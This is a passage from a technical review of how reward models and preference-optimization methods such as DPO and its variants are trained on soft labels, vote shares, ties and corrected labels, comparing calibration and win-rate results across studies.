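All the training and test votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the table measures how well small judges predict a larger model's simulated votes. The researchers also tested the judges on PandaLM, a dataset with three human votes per sample, but they measured only agreement with the majority, not how well the judges predict human vote shares. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, and the supervised one did so 68.6% of the time.

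The squared errors are a better guide than the calibration errors, which the researchers seem to have measured against the majority verdict. If they had scored the judges on individual votes, their Brier scores would exceed the squared errors by the same amount for every method, but the amount varies. As Kohli notes, a model that correctly predicts a 62% share looks underconfident when measured against the majority label.

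Even the best judge had a squared error of 0.076, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.28. Chance in the ten test votes can account for at most 0.025 of that squared error. The difference between labels of 0.70 and 0.81 is only 0.11, which is small compared with the typical miss.

Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on Gemma, where one fitted factor beat supervised training on ten votes per prompt. It can't correct a bias toward whichever response comes first, because it never changes which response is rated higher. After scaling, Gemma's verdict still changed on about 20% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, compared with 11% after training with the Brier reward.

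### Graded votes and ties

Annotators can also give more information per vote. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, study labels such as "slightly better" and "same". They assume only that the labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label across annotators equals the share of the population that prefers a given response. For example, if 80% of people prefer A and the labels are scored 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", the assumption holds when 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", because the average is 0.8.

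Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, all unbiased grading systems have the same expected loss, and a model with enough data learns the same probabilities from any of them. The systems differ in how noisy their labels are. In the example, one label has a variance of 0.16 with yes-or-no votes and 0.06 with the "same" option. Liu and colleagues prove that a model never fits random noise more easily with unbiased graded labels than with yes-or-no votes.

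The assumption is hard to meet because annotators normally report how much they themselves prefer a response. If everyone slightly prefers A, the share of the population preferring A is 1.00, but the average label is 0.75 if "slightly better" is coded as 0.75. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Its experiments use 80%, and its plain-language summary uses 60%. In log odds, 0.80 is 3.4 times as far from one half as 0.60 is, so the choice of number can change the label more than extremizing by a factor of 1.73 would.

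The experiments used simulated votes. A large reward model's scores defined the "true" share for each pair, and the researchers drew labels from those shares to train two smaller models.

| Training label | Llama 1B, loss on new pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2B, loss on new pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True share | 0.571 | 81.9% | 0.570 | 87.0% |
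| Five grades | 0.571 | 81.0% | 0.570 | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 0.572 | 80.2% | 0.570 | 85.8% |
| One yes-or-no vote | 0.574 | 76.7% | 0.571 | 82.4% |

On new pairs from the same source, training on single votes worked almost as well as training on the exact shares, as the theory of proper scoring rules predicts. The noise in single votes reduced accuracy more on RewardBench, a separate benchmark of response pairs with one response labeled as better. Adding a "same" option recovered most of the accuracy lost there.

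In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and varied how many were ties. Without ties, the loss against the true shares was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 a model would score by always answering 0.50. The two models picked the better response on 92% and 94% of new pairs, but they were very overconfident. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60, and accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Ties brought no consistent gain on RewardBench. They mainly lowered the models' confidence, and too many ties lowered it too much. The loss was lowest with a quarter of the pairs tied for Llama and half for Gemma.

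### Confidence on contested pairs

Training on human vote shares instead of majority labels also makes reward models less confident. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models both ways in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The table shows their results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data and label | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
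|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiPref, vote share | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, vote share | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Training on vote shares gave better probabilities for human preferences with both MultiPref and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, majority labels did better than vote shares with MultiPref but worse with HelpSteer3, which is only weak evidence that majority labels suit questions with a designated answer.

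Training on raw vote shares did not always prevent overconfidence. The HelpSteer3 model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.267 on PPE-P, worse than the 0.250 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5. It would have scored 0.238 by always giving its preferred response a probability of 0.61, which matches its accuracy. Its predictions on this benchmark therefore needed shrinking toward 0.5, even though its training labels included minority votes. The cause may be that PPE-P differs from the training data, a problem that correcting the training labels wouldn't necessarily fix.

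Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models are less confident where people disagree. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.66 when most of them rated the two responses as tied. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. On HelpSteer2 the drops were smaller, from 0.75 to 0.72 when annotators agreed and from 0.67 to 0.63 when most rated the responses as tied.

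This lower confidence didn't help identify contested pairs. The researchers measured how often a pair on which annotators strongly disagreed had a smaller score gap than a pair on which they agreed, where 0.50 is chance. On MultiPref, this rate was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all the votes. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.48 and 0.49. Extremizing or shrinking every prediction by the same factor would leave these results unchanged, because the gaps would stay in the same order.

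An AI judge with no training on these votes had the same weakness. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of the pairs where they disagreed.

A model that predicts a mean and a spread for each response's score did somewhat better, at 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was also trained on ties and on how strongly annotators preferred a response, so the richer labels may explain part of the gain. Fang and colleagues point out that pairwise votes alone can't determine the mean and the spread, because doubling both for every response leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. They added labels from another AI model for whether each response passes a low and a high quality threshold. With one set of these labels, the MultiPref model's Brier score fell to 0.167 on RewardBench, but on PPE-P it was 0.239, no better than that of the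 ordinary model trained on vote shares.

### Disagreement as a margin

An earlier attempt to handle contested pairs left the hard label alone and changed the score gap that the model has to reach. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training pair and converted the votes into a margin:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−[score gap − margin])))

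Here the score gap is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. The margin is 1 if the ten votes are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly.

This loss extremizes, although the researchers describe it as regularization. Suppose 70% of the recorded choices on many similar pairs favor A and the simulated votes split seven to three. The margin is then 0.4, and the model's predicted probability for A settles at 0.74 instead of 0.70. With a 90% share and a nine-to-one split, it settles at 0.95. The loss multiplies the log odds by about 1.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, so it extremizes most where the votes agree.

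The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and their average estimate served as the reference share. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these shares rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and the average error fell from 0.26 to 0.23. For prompts with one correct answer, both measures barely changed.

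It is doubtful that the margin caused the improvement. The baseline was a publicly released reward model, while the new one was freshly trained with its own learning rate. The study includes no model retrained without the margin. In one of its examples, the probability of preferring "fall" to "summer" as the best season drops from 0.85 to 0.62. A margin never weakens the push toward the recorded winner, so it doesn't readily explain that drop.

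### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model can represent a seven-to-three split only as a modest gap between two responses' scores, and training to maximize the score may still favor the majority's response every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead proposes a weighted set of reward models. Each model ranks one response above the other, and the set is calibrated if the total weight of the models that rank a response higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

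The set of reward models can be small. If each model copies the preferences of one of k randomly chosen people, then on a pair with a true share of p, the share among the models has a mean squared error of p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 reward models therefore has an average squared error of no more than 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so in practice the researchers add one model at a time, training each to predict the existing set's errors.

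They also prove that raw vote shares are a sound training target. With n votes per pair, the expected squared error against the observed shares is:

error against the true shares + average of p(1−p)/n

The second term is the sampling error of the votes, which is the same for every set of reward models. A set that minimizes expected error against the observed shares therefore also minimizes error against the true shares, without any shrinking. With limited data, a model may still fit chance variation in the votes.

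On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always gives a definite verdict. That standard is easy to beat, because when annotators split seven to three on a pair, a model that gives a definite verdict has an error of at least 0.09, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 0.70 has none. The experiment therefore doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than a single model's probabilities do. In one of the datasets, PersonalLLM, the "annotators" are themselves reward models.

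### Raw, shrunk and extremized shares

None of these studies trains the same model on raw, shrunk and extremized vote shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) comes closest. It uses CIFAR-10H, the image collection with about 50 labels per image, to compare training on vote shares with training on one randomly drawn vote per image, redrawn on each pass through the data. It also tests majority labels and label smoothing, and scores each model by its cross-entropy against the vote shares.

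| Training label | Loss on new images |
|---|---:|
| One vote, redrawn each pass | 0.505 |
| Vote share | 0.510 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 |
| Majority label | 0.728 |

With all the votes available, training on individual votes worked as well as training on vote shares. When the researchers kept only five votes per image, individual votes gave a loss of 0.560, compared with 0.586 for vote shares. This difference may be chance, because with five runs per setting no single comparison stays significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If it is real, it must come from how training proceeds, since both methods have the same expected loss during training.

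Keeping the same vote for 50 passes before drawing another raised the loss substantially, from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer who has only one vote per pair can't redraw it, so making few passes through the data is safer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trained its models for only one pass.

Label smoothing in this study moves every label inward by the same amount, regardless of how the votes split, so it doesn't test shrinking a vote share. Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs did test this, and the result depended on the number of votes and the strength of the shrinkage.

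In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained hate-speech classifiers on a softmax of each post's one to five votes. As in Wright and Augenstein's tests, the softmax moves a two-to-one split away from 50–50 and a unanimous vote toward it. The classifiers were slightly better calibrated than those trained on majority labels, but their predictions were often still confident on contested posts. The researchers didn't train on raw vote shares, so the improvement could come from keeping the minority votes or from the softmax.

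A developer could run the missing comparison on existing preference data. MultiPref has four votes per pair, enough to train one model on raw shares, one on shrunk shares and one on extremized shares. The developer could then compare the models' Brier scores on individual votes for new pairs. Random variation in those votes adds the same expected amount to every model's score, so with enough pairs, the model with the lowest score has the predictions closest to the true shares.

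## Evidence from training language models on altered labels

A model can predict votes better without writing better responses. Researchers usually measure response quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, normally a stronger language model, prefers the trained model's response to another model's. Two studies from 2024 compared hard and soft labels this way and reached opposite conclusions about training on soft labels. Both used models from 2023 that are far weaker than current ones.

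### Reddit scores as votes

Cho and colleagues' method, vote-based preference optimization, trains on vote shares shrunk with c = 1. They tested it on pairs of Reddit comments that reply to the same post. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the model it started from, using 360 prompts from Reddit and 805 from another collection, Alpaca Farm. A win rate of 50% therefore means that preference training did not improve the model.

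The table shows win rates for LLaMA 7B. The second column gives the label that each loss effectively assigns to the recorded winner. Identity preference optimization (IPO) belongs in this comparison because, as *C2-DPO* (2025) points out, its fixed target for the score gap works like a soft label, here about 0.62. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

| Method | Label for the winner | Reddit prompts | Reddit, length-controlled | Alpaca Farm |
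|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.3 | 1.75 | 39.6% | 25.4% | 26.6% |
| Robust DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 1.125 | 36.5% | 24.3% | 28.1% |
| DPO | 1 | 42.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| Conservative DPO, 0.1 | 0.9 | 42.3% | 28.9% | 35.0% |
| Conservative DPO, 0.3 | 0.7 | 48.4% | 38.0% | 52.1% |
| IPO | 0.62 | 48.8% | 42.5% | 51.9% |
| Vote-based DPO | depends on votes | 51.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% |

Among the methods that do not use the votes, win rates mostly rise as the label gets closer to 0.5. Robust DPO, which extremizes, did worst. Its flip rate of 0.3 was probably too high, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 0.05 and 0.2. But robust DPO also did worse than plain DPO at a flip rate of 0.1.

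Plain DPO made LLaMA 7B worse than before training, so these results mainly show which loss functions reduce that harm. A fixed label of 0.7, which uses no vote counts, closed about two thirds of the gap between DPO and vote-based DPO on Reddit prompts and 85% of it on Alpaca Farm. Vote-based DPO's remaining lead of about three points could be chance, because each win rate has an uncertainty of roughly two points. No method beat the starting model on either set of prompts after adjustment for length.

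With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, DPO improved on the starting model, and vote-based DPO beat DPO by only 0.5 points on Reddit prompts and 1.1 on Alpaca Farm. Conservative DPO at 0.3 did worse than DPO, by 2.3 and 6.3 points respectively. Moving labels toward 0.5 apparently helped LLaMA because training on hard labels had pushed it too far.

The experiment provides little evidence about shrinking in particular, because many of the vote counts are large. In one pair, the comments scored 6,018 and 21, and shrinking lowers the share only from 0.9965 to 0.9964. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on raw shares, which is needed to separate the effect of shrinking from the effect of using vote counts at all.

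Reddit users vote on each comment separately, and the dataset scores a comment by its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one. Cho and colleagues compute shares from these scores, treating scores of 14 and 9 as if 23 people had compared the two comments and 14 had chosen the first. But some users may have upvoted both, and many may have seen only one. A score of 14 could also come from 13 upvotes or from 113 upvotes and 100 downvotes, and their shrinkage formula treats those two cases as equally strong evidence.

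An appendix varies c for Pythia 2.8B. The table adds the labels that each value gives to two pairs of scores.

| c | Label for 101 to 9 | Label for 14 to 9 | Win rate on Alpaca Farm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 49.1% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 53.1% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 48.3% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 50.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that c = 1 is best. But the first two rows have almost identical labels and win rates eight points apart, which shrinkage can't readily explain. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap. When *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) repeated training with three random seeds for each of two methods, win rates had standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.4 points, though small models like Pythia may vary more. The gap is also several times larger than vote-based DPO's lead over plain DPO with the same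 model. The main results use c = 1 and the same Alpaca Farm prompts, so choosing the best of five values on those prompts biases the results in the method's favor. The c = 0.3 setting comes closest to a test of raw shares, and its win rate was lower than plain DPO's 55.9%.

Cho and colleagues' second dataset, UltraFeedback, has no votes, so they converted GPT-4's score s for each response, from 1 to 10, into 2^s votes. Scores of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes, which give a label of 0.67. With Pythia 2.8B, vote-based DPO won 57.4% of comparisons and DPO won 50.1%, although the test prompts came from the training set. DPO's responses were about twice as long as those of vote-based DPO and were often repetitive or rambling. The journal version, published in July 2026, extends the method to reward models.

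### Using the share as a weight

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the soft label differently. If p is the label of the preferred response, between 0.5 and 1, the method multiplies the score gap by 2p − 1 and then applies the ordinary DPO loss:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1) × score gap)))

A pair labeled 0.50 has no effect on training, and a pair labeled 1 has its full effect. In between, the label determines how strongly the pair pushes the model, always toward the preferred response. Conservative DPO instead uses the label as a target and pushes the model back once its preference probability exceeds the label. The table shows the push for a label of 0.70 as the score gap grows.

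| Score gap | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

Conservative and geometric DPO start with the same gradient. Conservative DPO stops widening the gap at 0.85, where the model predicts 0.70, while geometric DPO keeps widening it. The geometric loss doesn't limit the gap, so for a single pair it has the same target as a hard label but approaches it more slowly when the label is moderate.

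The two losses also treat a tie differently. With a label of 0.50, conservative DPO forces the two responses' scores to be equal, even if the model had learned from other pairs that one response is better. This is reasonable if annotators compared the responses carefully and split evenly, but not if they had no basis for choosing. *PLC-DPO* (2026) argues that most methods for noisy labels don't clearly distinguish pairs that carry no information from pairs with a correct or flipped label.

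The researchers tested the losses with Google's PaLM 2-XS. The soft labels were the probabilities that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to each response being preferable, averaged over both orders of presenting the responses. The researchers thresholded these probabilities at one half to get the hard labels. One dataset, Plasma Plan, contains plans for everyday tasks such as going to see a movie. PaLM 2-L also judged the trained models' responses against GPT-4's, either by naming a winner or by giving a probability.

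| Training | Plasma Plan, winner named | Plasma Plan, average probability | Anthropic Helpful, winner named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 24.5% | 39.9% | 5.7% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.7% | 45.5% | 16.1% |
| Geometric DPO | 72.4% | 55.9% | 19.8% |

On Plasma Plan, conservative DPO, which uses soft labels as targets, did badly, while geometric DPO, which uses them as weights, did well. Win rates exaggerate the differences, because a response that the judge slightly prefers counts as a full win. Geometric DPO led plain DPO by 6.2 points in win rate but by 1.6 points in the judge's average probability. On Anthropic Helpful, a set of conversations, conservative DPO almost matched plain DPO.

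Conservative DPO wrote worse plans but predicted preferences best, with the highest average accuracy over three sets of pairs. On those sets, plain DPO picked the preferred plan in 94.0% of pairs like those in its training data, but in only 61.6% of pairs with plans by GPT-4 and 66.3% of pairs with plans by GPT-3.5.

### Why the two studies disagree

DPO, the hard-label baseline, had different effects in the two studies. It lowered LLaMA 7B's performance, so a loss that stopped the score gap from growing helped. On Plasma Plan, DPO raised the win rate from 24.5% to 66.2%, and stopping early lost much of that gain. The Pythia results also fit this explanation, since smoothing hurt performance where DPO had improved it.

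*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes the poor plans to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. With greedy decoding, a model always writes the most likely next word, so only the peak of its distribution affects the output. The researchers illustrate this with 100 possible actions, ordered by steadily rising reward, and training data concentrated around two of them, one with low reward and one with high reward. A model trained on soft labels reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, but its most likely action stayed near the low-reward peak. Hard labels and geometric weighting each moved the most likely action to the high-reward peak.

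However, the example uses a β of 1, while DPO did best on Plasma Plan with a β of 0.1. The lower value makes each difference in score count ten times as much, which should make it easier to leave a bad peak, so it might have helped conservative DPO. The researchers plot results for several values of β only for plain and geometric DPO, which did best at 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) supports the broader point about mismatch. It compares many possible models in a small example with three responses and finds pairs in which the model with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate.

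A model that always sides with the majority gets a higher win rate than one whose answers match the split in opinion. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, the opposing model gives each answer half the time, and identical answers count as half a win. If a randomly chosen person judges, a model that always answers A wins 55% of the time, and one that answers A 60% of the time wins 51%. If the judge always picks the majority's favorite, they win 75% and 55% of the time. PaLM 2-L was close to the second kind of judge on Plasma Plan, because it had also supplied the training labels. A developer who wants a model's answers to reflect the split in a population therefore can't use the win rate to choose a correction.

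Later experiments haven't settled the question. *ADPO* (2025) compared soft and hard labels in 12 synthetic scenarios with ten runs each. Hard labels did better in seven, mainly those with heavy noise, and soft labels in five, mainly those where the test data differed from the training data. Each type of scenario had only three versions, and usually one kind of label did better in two of them and the other in the third.

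### From a 60:40 preference to near-certain behavior

Even when a reward model predicts every preference correctly, a language model trained on it can ignore the minority's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference collapse. If 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model scores A slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximize that score will always answer A.

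Training usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. Under this penalty, the ideal trained model's odds of answering A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap/β). For a 60:40 preference for A, exp(score gap) is 1.5. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and β is 1, the trained model answers A 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it answers A 98% of the time.

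The next table shows this calculation for six votes out of ten. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns each label exactly and that the starting model favors neither answer.

| Label | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shrunk with c = 1, 0.58 | 58% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Raw share, 0.60 | 60% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Extremized by 1.73, 0.67 | 67% | 99.9% | 100% |

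At a β of 0.1, the choice of label changes the frequency of the majority answer by about three percentage points, and greedy decoding removes that difference. Getting 60:40 behavior from the labels alone would require a label of 0.51. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled responses sharpens behavior further. *DARC* (2026) uses this selection with models trained by conservative and robust DPO. If a model answers A 60% of the time, A scores higher than the alternative, and the system keeps the highest-scoring of four samples, the system will answer A 97% of the time.

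The starting model can also distort the result. If it favors B by 9 to 1, the same 60:40 preference for A gives A a probability of 14% at a β of 1 and 87% at a β of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues found that when they drew two responses at random, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suggest this is partly because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and word fragments, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

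The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many responses. In theory, each response then gets a probability proportional to exp(score), which preserves the 60:40 split. Applying this to every possible string of text would also give probability to nonsense, so the practical version matches preferences only among responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability.

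Preference matching reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. In the Llama runs with a β of 0.1, the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33, and the average response nearly doubled in length. A considerable mismatch remained even though the method was designed to remove it. These comparisons treat the reward model's preferences as correct, so they don't show whether the models came closer to people's actual preferences.

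### Limiting an AI judge's confidence

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic tried shrinking label probabilities strongly toward 50%. It replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model, which was given two responses and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. The model's probabilities for the two responses became soft labels for 182,831 comparisons. Anthropic trained a single reward model on these labels and on human helpfulness labels for 135,296 comparisons.

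Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which the researchers attributed to the feedback model's fairly good calibration. When they asked the model to reason in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually ended by naming an option. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved them further, so the researchers used the narrower range. Without a limit, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

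The researchers judged these improvements qualitatively and published no win rates for the different ranges. Limiting a probability also differs from shrinking it in proportion, because the narrower range turns both 0.65 and 0.99 into 0.60. The label then records which response the model chose but almost nothing about its confidence, and it resembles the target in conservative DPO with a rate of 0.4.

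The correction makes sense for this judge, whose stated confidence came from having already committed to an answer. Another way to recover its uncertainty is to repeat the reasoning several times and average the verdicts, which is one of three methods for obtaining soft scores in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025). *Constitutional AI* mentions sampling several chains of reasoning but uses limits instead. The limits probably also reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness in the reward model, because they cap the score gap implied by the AI labels at 0.41, while the human helpfulness labels had no cap. That shift may have helped, since the project's overtrained models became harsh and preachy, but this benefit would not show which correction is right for a single set of votes.

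### Correcting individual labels

Methods that correct each pair separately can change which response a label favors, whereas a common factor or smoothing rate never does. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons in different orders, then averaged the models' score differences between the two responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favored the response that the annotator had rejected. In one such pair, the annotator had preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study advice.

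To check the averages, they compared the validation labels with GPT-4's choices. The original label matched GPT-4's choice on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest average gap, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each average gap into a soft label. The study advice example, with an average gap of −5.86, went from a hard label of 1 to a soft label of 0.003.

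With Llama-2-7B, the model trained on these soft labels beat the ordinarily trained model on 69 of 100 potentially harmful prompts and lost on seven. On ordinary requests for help, it won 24 and lost 16. Reversing the labels with the lowest average gaps did almost as well, with 66 wins and ten losses on harmful prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the two methods scored 55.2 and 55.3 against a baseline of 50. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting labels that favor the wrong response. GPT-4 models judged all the comparisons, so some of the reversed labels may have recorded real human preferences that differ from GPT-4's judgments.

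Information about how strong a preference is can also help. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) set the margin for each pair using annotations of which of two comparisons showed the stronger preference. Randomizing those annotations lowered the win rate of both versions of the method, which shows that the information in the annotations mattered and not just the change of loss. The study of Reddit votes lacks this useful control. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the difference between two responses' ratings and reports high win rates against every other method it tested, with Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models.

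How much there is to correct also depends on the kind of error. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels in Anthropic's conversation data and measured how often Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO, ranked two responses correctly. Flipping 20% of labels at random lowered accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.9%, but flips that depended on the responses' lengths lowered it to 51.7% at a rate of 10%. Errors tied to a feature of the response teach the model a false pattern, which Robust DPO can't remove because it assumes a single random flip rate.

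Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, assume that annotators share one underlying preference and sometimes record the opposite. If an annotator is right with probability η, and the model currently gives the recorded winner a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is:

w = pη / (pη + (1−p)(1−η))

The method uses w as the soft label, then updates both the model and its estimate of η. This is the Dawid–Skene procedure with the language model's own predictions in place of other annotators' votes. With η at 0.9 and an undecided model, w is 0.90, the same as in ordinary label smoothing. It rises to 0.99 if the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.90, and falls to 0.08 if the model gives it 0.01, in which case the soft label favors the other response. The soft labels therefore start out shrunk toward 0.5 and move toward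 0 or 1 as the model becomes confident.

Cao and colleagues added the technique to four training methods and tested two models on three measures, and all 24 results improved. For DPO on Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 28.5% to 35.5% when η started at 0.9. Starting η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. The researchers appear to have used the same benchmarks they report to choose the best setting.

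The training data didn't identify annotators, so the main experiments treat all labels as coming from one person. As a result, the method cannot directly distinguish an unreliable annotator from a minority with different tastes. Cao and colleagues accept this, writing that for an algorithm seeking a single preference, structured disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise". In a separate test, they added random errors to copies of a dataset, and the estimated reliability closely followed the true value. Random errors are the easiest case because they don't form a pattern the model could learn.

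*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses annotators' identities, but in simulated robot tasks rather than language. Each crowd had 7, 11 or 15 simulated users, who all judged every pair of movements, and most users were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The method gives more weight to users whose votes tend to agree with the rest of the crowd, then uses the winner of the weighted vote as a hard label. Its labels were more accurate than majority votes in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. Robots trained on its labels also performed better than robots trained on majority votes when the crowd was one where the accuracy of the two methods differed by about four points, but the advantage was small for a crowd where they were about equally accurate.

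In another test, 11 of 15 users wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups. The weights of the four who wanted jumping were mostly negative, so a combined label would have counted their votes as evidence for the opposite choice. Chhan and colleagues suggest using the weights to find such groups. In a crowd of 150, they sorted users automatically and made separate labels for each group, with error rates of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority. The method needs every user to judge every pair, which preference datasets for language models almost never provide. It also found no groups once the robot had learned to run and jump well enough to satisfy both, because the users no longer disagreed about its movements.
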